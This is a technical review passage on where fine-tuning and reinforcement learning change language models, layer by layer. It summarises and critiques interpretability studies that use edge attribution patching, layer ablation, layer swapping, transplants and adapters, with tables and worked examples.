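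Activation patching changes connections within a model. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can separate what each component (an attention head or feed-forward block) sends to each later one and treat it as a connection, or edge. They run the model on a normal input and on a corrupted one, in which the information needed for the task is masked. Then they replace one edge's normal contribution with its corrupted one and record how far the score for the right answer falls.

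Testing every edge this way takes a separate run for each. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects from gradients instead:

S = |average of ∇L · Δa|,

where L is the score for the right answer, ∇L is its gradient at the receiving component's input, and Δa is the difference between the sending component's normal and corrupted contributions. The estimate is exact only if L changes in a straight line. If L = a² and corruption lowers a from 1 to 0, the gradient is 2 and so is the estimate, but L really falls by 1. Since the formula averages over texts before taking the absolute value, an edge that helps on half of the texts and does equal harm on the rest scores zero.

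A high EAP score is evidence that the fine-tuned model uses an edge, but fine-tuning may not have changed that edge. Only a comparison with the model before fine-tuning could show whether it did.

### Important connections and changed layers

Li and colleagues fully fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on six datasets. Two involved classifying reviews as positive or negative, two answering questions about a passage, and two translating English into French. To corrupt the inputs, they masked the words that conveyed a review's sentiment, the answer in the passage, or the whole English sentence. When they kept only the 400 edges with the highest EAP scores and set the contributions of all others to zero, the models retained at least 90% of their performance.

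The important edges clustered in a few layers, and many layers contributed almost nothing. To measure the clustering, Li and colleagues added up the scores in each layer, divided by the total to get a share pₗ, and calculated the normalised entropy

H = −Σ pₗ log pₗ / log N,

where N is the number of layers. H is 1 if every layer has the same share and 0 if one layer has everything. The values ranged from 0.40 to 0.74. In a 32-layer model, an even spread over 4 layers would give 0.40, and an even spread over 13 layers would give 0.74.

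Changes in attention, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new attention patterns, were spread over more layers. But part of this difference comes from the method, because the entropy for importance uses only the top 400 edges while the entropy for attention uses every head. Keeping only the largest attention changes would have lowered that entropy too. Each edge also joins two layers, so the importance profile across layers depends on which of the two is counted.

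The layers whose attention changed most were often not the ones with the most important edges. The clustering also doesn't simply follow CKA, which changed most from a relative depth of about 0.9 to the output. Li and colleagues conclude that change is only weakly correlated with causal importance, but they base this on comparing the two profiles and give no correlation coefficient. We would expect a weak correlation if fine-tuning mostly relied on components that already worked, like layer 3 in the invented addition model. It could also arise if small changes to some components had large effects.

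Because EAP is an approximation, Li and colleagues checked it by actually patching the top 400 edges in three of the datasets. Performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges. The gap was widest for translation in Llama-3.2-1B (82% against 44%) and narrowest for translation in GPT-2 Small (80% against 67%). The ranking therefore does identify edges that matter more than random ones. However, GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges if each head's query, key and value inputs count separately. Corrupting a random 1% of them destroys more than half of the performance, which is surprising and suggests that the performance score is sensitive to almost any disturbance. The choice of masking word also mattered somewhat, as edge rankings made with other words correlated at 0.71 to 0.72 with the original.

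Another experiment suggests that fine-tuning does alter important components. Training on one task usually made the models worse at a different kind of task, and the drop tended to be larger when the two tasks shared more of their top edges. Li and colleagues then froze the shared components while training on the first task. In nine tests on two models, performance on the second task was 2% to 84% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. However, freezing any large set of components might limit the damage, so the result should be compared with freezing the same number of randomly chosen components.

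None of the six datasets requires several steps of reasoning, and the largest model has 7 billion parameters. A model that labels reviews or copies an answer from a passage may rely on different layers from one that solves mathematics problems.

### The same layers matter for mathematics before and after post-training

*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) removes one layer at a time from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It tests four versions of each model: the pretrained model, one trained to follow instructions, one trained on the output of a stronger model, and one trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It evaluates them on GSM8K, the harder MATH500, and TriviaQA, which asks factual questions.

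Removing layer 23 from Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 from Llama, lowered accuracy on both mathematics tests more than removing any other layer, except for a few at the ends of the models. This was true of all four versions and at all five levels of difficulty in MATH500. Removing one of these layers lowered accuracy by 60% to 80%, whereas the largest drops on TriviaQA were only 10% to 30%. The models could no longer write coherent text without their earliest layers, but Qwen without layer 23 still wrote fluently and got its mathematics wrong.

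Llama's critical layers are at a relative depth of about 0.5 to 0.6, but Qwen's single critical layer is at about 0.85, which is late by this report's definition. So whether the critical layers are middle or late can depend on the model, even when the task is the same.

Nepal and colleagues also clustered token vectors at each layer and compared the clusters with those after the first layer. The clusters diverged most sharply between layers 20 and 25 in Qwen and between layers 13 and 18 in Llama. The researchers suggest that the critical layers combine different kinds of token, such as numbers and operators, but call this analysis exploratory. It used one long prompt for each task, one containing 14 mathematics problems and the other 20 trivia questions.

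They conclude that pretraining establishes the layers specialised for mathematics and that later training refines the model's behaviour without restructuring them. The results are evidence against the idea that post-training moves the main computation to another part of the model. If RLVR had taught Qwen to solve problems using other layers, removing layer 23 should have hurt the trained model less than the original.

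However, removing a whole layer may not reveal changes inside it. Suppose RLVR post-training raises accuracy from 50% to 80%, and removing layer 23 lowers both the pretrained and RLVR models to 10%. Layer 23 is critical in both models, but this result doesn't show whether training improved layer 23 itself, improved the input that layer 12 supplies to it, or only made the last layers format the answer correctly. To tell these cases apart, one could put the pretrained layer 23 back into the RLVR model and measure how much of the 30-point gain disappears.

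The contrast with TriviaQA may also reflect the length of the answers. If removing a layer caused a wrong token 1% of the time, a 200-token solution would be free of errors only 13% of the time, but a three-token answer would be correct 97% of the time. At an error rate of 0.1%, the 200-token solution would be free of errors 82% of the time. A model can recover from some errors, but small differences between layers still lead to large differences in accuracy when answers are long. Giving the models most of a correct solution and asking only for the next number would reduce this effect.

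### Where mathematics and language experts changed

Reverting layers avoids this problem because it undoes only what training changed. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on English mathematics word problems to produce mathematics "experts". They also trained language experts on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese, without any mathematics.

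The maps of the changes show, for each weight matrix, how many rows had an average absolute change above a threshold. In the mathematics experts, the first 16 of 32 layers stayed largely unchanged, while both the attention and feed-forward matrices changed in the second half. In the language experts, the attention matrices changed most in the first and last couple of layers, and the feed-forward matrices hardly changed until the last few. The maps can't be used to compare how much the two kinds of expert changed, because their thresholds differed.

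When Bandarkar and colleagues reverted the first five and last two layers of the mathematics experts, the improvement in mathematics remained. The changes in those seven layers were therefore unnecessary once the other 25 had changed. This is limited evidence about where the skill is located, because the first five layers had barely changed. The researchers had also already found that they could undo the smallest 20% to 30% of the changes without losing the gain, and seven of 32 layers is about 22%. Reverting seven middle layers instead would show whether the position of the reverted layers matters.

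The researchers then replaced the first few and last few layers of a mathematics expert with those of a language expert. They averaged the two models' embeddings and output heads, and often the layers next to each boundary. The next table gives average scores on MGSM, a set of translated GSM8K problems. Each expert score is the mean over three models, and each swapped-model score is the mean over the nine possible pairs.

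| Language | Untuned | Language experts | Mathematics experts | Swapped, default settings | Swapped, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 22.7 | 23.0 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 37.1 | 38.7 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.5 | 40.1 |

Swapping layers raised scores in Swahili and Telugu but lowered them in Japanese. With the default settings, the average across the four languages is about 32.7, the same as for the mathematics experts alone. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the swapped models outperform the individual experts by 10%. The best settings add about a point, but they were chosen using the same test scores.

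The English results are better evidence about which layers carry the mathematical skill. Fine-tuning raised the English score from 56.0 to 66.2, and the score was still 64.7 after the default swap with the Swahili experts. The model kept about 85% of the gain even though its outermost layers came from experts trained without mathematics. This supports the idea that the outermost layers mostly handle the language while the others handle the mathematics. It doesn't show whether the skill is in the middle or late layers, because at most the last two layers came directly from the language expert, and most of the last fifth of the model kept its mathematics training. Zhao and colleagues' swaps in OLMo 2 did replace the entire last fifth, but they were evaluated on a test where fine-tuning had hardly changed the score.

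### Transplants between visual reasoning models

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, examined models that answer questions about images. They used three published training recipes, called OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and Revisual, each consisting of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. They divided the layers into equal thirds and copied one or more of the thirds from the final model into the SFT model. These are the scores on mathematics problems given as text:

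| Layers taken from the final model | OpenMMReasoner | MMR1 | Revisual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 78 | 60 | 81 |
| Early third | 73 | 79 | 85 |
| Middle third | 80 | 56 | 86 |
| Late third | 73 | 64 | 84 |
| Early and middle | 78 | 64 | 84 |
| Middle and late | 81 | 61 | 85 |
| All (final model) | 78 | 62 | 88 |

Li, Li and Zhou conclude that reinforcement learning refines the middle and late layers, because transplanting both improved reasoning scores by 3, 1 and 4 points in the three recipes. But reinforcement learning had added nothing to the reasoning score in OpenMMReasoner and only 2 points in MMR1, so there was little gain to attribute to any layers. The largest improvement in their table, 19 points, came from transplanting only the early third of MMR1's layers, and transplanting the middle third as well reduced the improvement to 4 points.

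They also tested whether a model could reach the right answer both from an image and from a written description of it. Transplanting the middle and late thirds raised this score by 4, 5 and 3 points. Transplanting the early and middle thirds raised it by 8, 4 and 2, slightly more on average. These results give some evidence that the middle third carries the skill, since both combinations include it, but none that the late third matters more than the early third. The scores are all whole numbers, so each test may have had about 100 questions, in which case differences of a few points could be chance.

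The researchers then repeated reinforcement learning on OpenMMReasoner with one third of the layers frozen. The SFT model scored much lower in this experiment than in the transplant experiment, so the scores in this table can be compared only with each other.

| Layers frozen during reinforcement learning | Text reasoning | Image and description |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no reinforcement learning | 26 | 21 |
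| None | 34 | 29 |
| Early third | 36 | 31 |
| Middle third | 38 | 29 |
| Late third | 34 | 27 |

The researchers describe changes in the middle and late layers as necessary for the gains. Their results contradict that for text reasoning, where freezing the late third preserved the whole gain of 8 points and freezing the middle third increased it to 12. On the image test, freezing the late third lost 2 of the 8 points. The two unfrozen thirds could apparently learn most of what the model needed, whichever third was frozen. This result concerns training, so the finished model could still depend on its late layers. In the model as it was before either stage of training, skipping late layers damaged reasoning the most.

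### A skill that has to start before the middle layers

In mathematics, it's hard to know how much of a skill the model already had. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (Jin, Deng and Wang, 2026) uses a simpler task on which pretrained models clearly fail. The model reads a short program containing a chain of assignments, such as `K = apple, B = K, D = B`, and has to predict what printing `D` would produce. A chain's length is its number of lines, three in this example. The program mixes in lines from one or more other chains, each starting with a different noun, so the model has to follow the references to find the right noun.

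The researchers summarise performance as reach, the longest chain that a model follows with at least 80% accuracy. If accuracy falls below 80% between two tested lengths, they draw a straight line between the two scores. For example, Qwen3-8B chose the right noun 83.5% of the time with three lines and 54% with four, so its reach was

3 + (83.5 − 80) / (83.5 − 54) ≈ 3.1.

Across thirteen pretrained models, reach ranged from 1.4 to 3.6 lines.

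Jin and colleagues then trained an adapter at the input of a single layer and froze the model. It replaces each token's vector h with

sh + BAh,

where BA has rank 8 and s is a learned number that stayed within 1% of 1 in their standard Qwen and Ouro adapters. In Qwen3-8B, this comes to 65,537 trainable numbers. With the adapter at layer 14 of 36 (they count from zero), the share of correct answers on 24-line chains rose from 15.5% to 99%. The adapter treats every token separately, so it can't follow a reference by itself. The frozen attention layers after it have to do that.

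Researchers trained separate adapters at different depths with the same data, rank and settings. In Qwen3-8B, moving the adapter from layer 20 to layer 21 reduced reach from 20.5 lines to 5.2. A similar limit appeared between layers 12 and 15 in OLMo-3-7B and between layers 13 and 15 in Llama-3.1-8B, both of which have 32 layers. All three limits are near the middle of the model, at a relative depth of roughly 0.4 to 0.6.

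The clearest comparison uses Ouro, a family of models that run text through the same layers four times. An adapter at a late layer can affect the middle layers on the next pass, so Jin and colleagues also tested adapters that were active only on the last pass.

| Model | Layers per pass | Adapter at layer | Reach with adapter | Reach without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 24 | 6 | 21.6 | 2.5 |
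| Ouro-1.4B | 24 | 20 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 48 | 12 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 48 | 24 | 4.7 | 2.6 |

In Ouro-1.4B, the adapter at layer 20 was almost useless. The number of layers after the adapter isn't enough to explain this, because in the larger model an adapter at layer 24 has 24 layers after it and still adds only about two lines. An adapter's effect depends on whether it comes before the layers that follow references.

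The scores for Ouro compare only the nouns at the start of the chains, so they don't show whether the adapter at layer 20 learned what an answer should look like. A test on Qwen3-8B distinguishes format from skill, because an answer counted only if the right noun scored higher than every other token in the vocabulary. With two chains of 24 lines, an adapter at layer 14 scored 96.5% and one at layer 26 scored 54.5%. The model without an adapter scored 15.5% on the same kind of program. Picking one of the two nouns at random would give 50%, so the adapter at layer 26 apparently taught the model to answer with a noun from the program, but not to find the right one.

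### What the middle layers do with the adapter

To examine the layers after the adapter, Jin and colleagues also trained simple linear classifiers to predict from each line's vector which chain the line belonged to. Without the adapter, the classifiers could identify the chain for only the first four lines in Qwen3-8B. With it, they could do so up to line 5 after layer 16, line 9 after layer 20 and line 16 after layer 22. The model seems to work out each line's chain from earlier lines, then use the result for later ones.

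To test whether the model needs this process, researchers blocked attention from each line to the line it refers to. Blocking it in layers 14 to 22 reduced accuracy to about 50% on chains of six, eight and twelve lines, no better than guessing between two chains. Blocking it in layers 23 to 29 left accuracy at 98% to 100%. These results are much stronger evidence of where the skill is located than an adapter's success alone, because they show in which layers the finished model needs the connection.

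The adapter and the skill are therefore in different places, much like layers 2 and 3 in the invented addition model. The frozen middle layers follow the references, using what the adapter provides. The model seems to have learned much of this ability during pretraining. With adapters trained on versions of OLMo saved during pretraining, reach was 10.2 lines after 84 billion tokens and 23.7 after 336 billion, while reach without an adapter stayed below two.

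In untuned Qwen3-8B, the noun stays at the line that introduced it until about layer 32 of 36, when the model copies it to the answer position. So the late layers retrieve the answer after the middle layers work out which chain is right.

The task is artificial, but early placement also helped on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers trained ordinary LoRA adapters on early, late or all layers.

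| Model | Gain with early layers | Gain with all layers | Gain with late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.0 | 12.8 | 0.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 10.6 | 10.8 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.1 | 20.9 | 10.7 |

Adapters in late layers gained almost nothing in two of the models, but in Llama they gained about half as much as adapters in early layers. Jin and colleagues didn't trace the computation on MuSiQue, and they gave the models only the relevant paragraphs. The benchmark results therefore support placing adapters early, but they don't show that the same process is responsible.

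### Middle layers reorganise, late layers hold the move

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train small models on tic-tac-toe, where a program can calculate the best move in every position. Learning the required format did not account for most of the gain in accuracy. Untrained models that were forced to use that format found the best move 0.4% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 27% to 76% after training.

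In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the activations changed most around layer 12 of 28. Nagar and Tan analysed them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They projected the features onto two dimensions and used an F-statistic to measure how well the main dimension separated groups of game positions. The F-statistic is higher when differences between groups are larger relative to differences within them. During training, it fell from 5,285 to 316 for positions grouped by whose turn it was and rose from 274 to 2,330 for positions grouped by stage of the game. It rose only from 82 to 194 for positions grouped by strategic situation, such as having to block the opponent.

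Training made information about the stage of the game more prominent, but simple classifiers could identify both the turn and the stage perfectly from the model's activations before training. They identified the strategic situation no better after training than before. Nagar and Tan conclude that the model learned to make more use of facts already explicit in the prompt.

The researchers then tested which activations determine the model's move. They took 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves, and copied the vector at the answer position from a run on one board into a run on the other. Copying it at layer 25 made the model choose the first board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without copying and 12 with a vector from an unrelated board. Copying it at layers 13, 17 or 21 had no effect. They conclude that the model's decision is in the late layers and doesn't come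 from the reorganised features in the middle layers.

Copying vectors at the answer position shows when the decision reaches that position, but the model may have computed it earlier at another token. Qwen3-8B, for example, selects which reference chain to follow well before layer 32, but the noun in the chain stays at its own line until about that layer. Copying a vector at the answer position in layer 13 would miss anything stored at the tokens describing the board. Success near the output is also partly inevitable, because copying the final vector after the last layer would always copy the prediction. Patching the board's tokens in the middle layers would show whether the model computes the move there.

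### Short reinforcement learning and answer format

Late layers may also matter because they control how the model presents an answer. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO. At each layer they studied, they fitted one sparse autoencoder to activations from the original model and all later checkpoints, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout training. The largest change in any feature's average activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, the last of the model's 28 layers.

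The features that became more active at layer 27 mostly responded to arithmetic operators, the symbols around formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps. Some that became less active responded to the objects and units in a problem. Du and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to begin its answer. Information about layout should be especially strong there, so the choice of token may favour this result.

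The researchers therefore also tested whether the features affected performance by adding the strengthened features' directions to the original model's activations at layer 27, without changing any weights. An answer counts toward strict accuracy only if it is correct and inside the required tags.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Answers with the required tags |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 9.2% |
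| Original with the added features | 19.2% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 53.3% |

Adding the features reproduced the gain from training, but adding random directions didn't. Accuracy changed much less when Du and colleagues scored answers regardless of format. Most of the measured improvement therefore came from making answers easier for the checker to find, and a change in the last layer was enough to produce it. Researchers who scored this model only by strict accuracy could easily have concluded that its late layers had learned mathematics.

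When the researchers trained the model for another 2,000 steps, it produced the tags in 98.3% of its answers, and its accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They interpret the rise in accuracy as a modest gain in reasoning that develops more slowly than the formatting. These percentages are consistent with a test of 120 questions. If the test was that size, the model answered 13 more questions correctly, a gain of a little under two standard errors, so the result needs confirming on a larger test.

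A separate experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B suggests that such gains can come from making existing abilities more reliable. Du and colleagues scored only the model's most likely answer to each GSM8K problem and took 29 problems that it got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. They then sampled the original model 64 times on each problem. It solved every problem at least once, and 23.5% of its attempts were correct.
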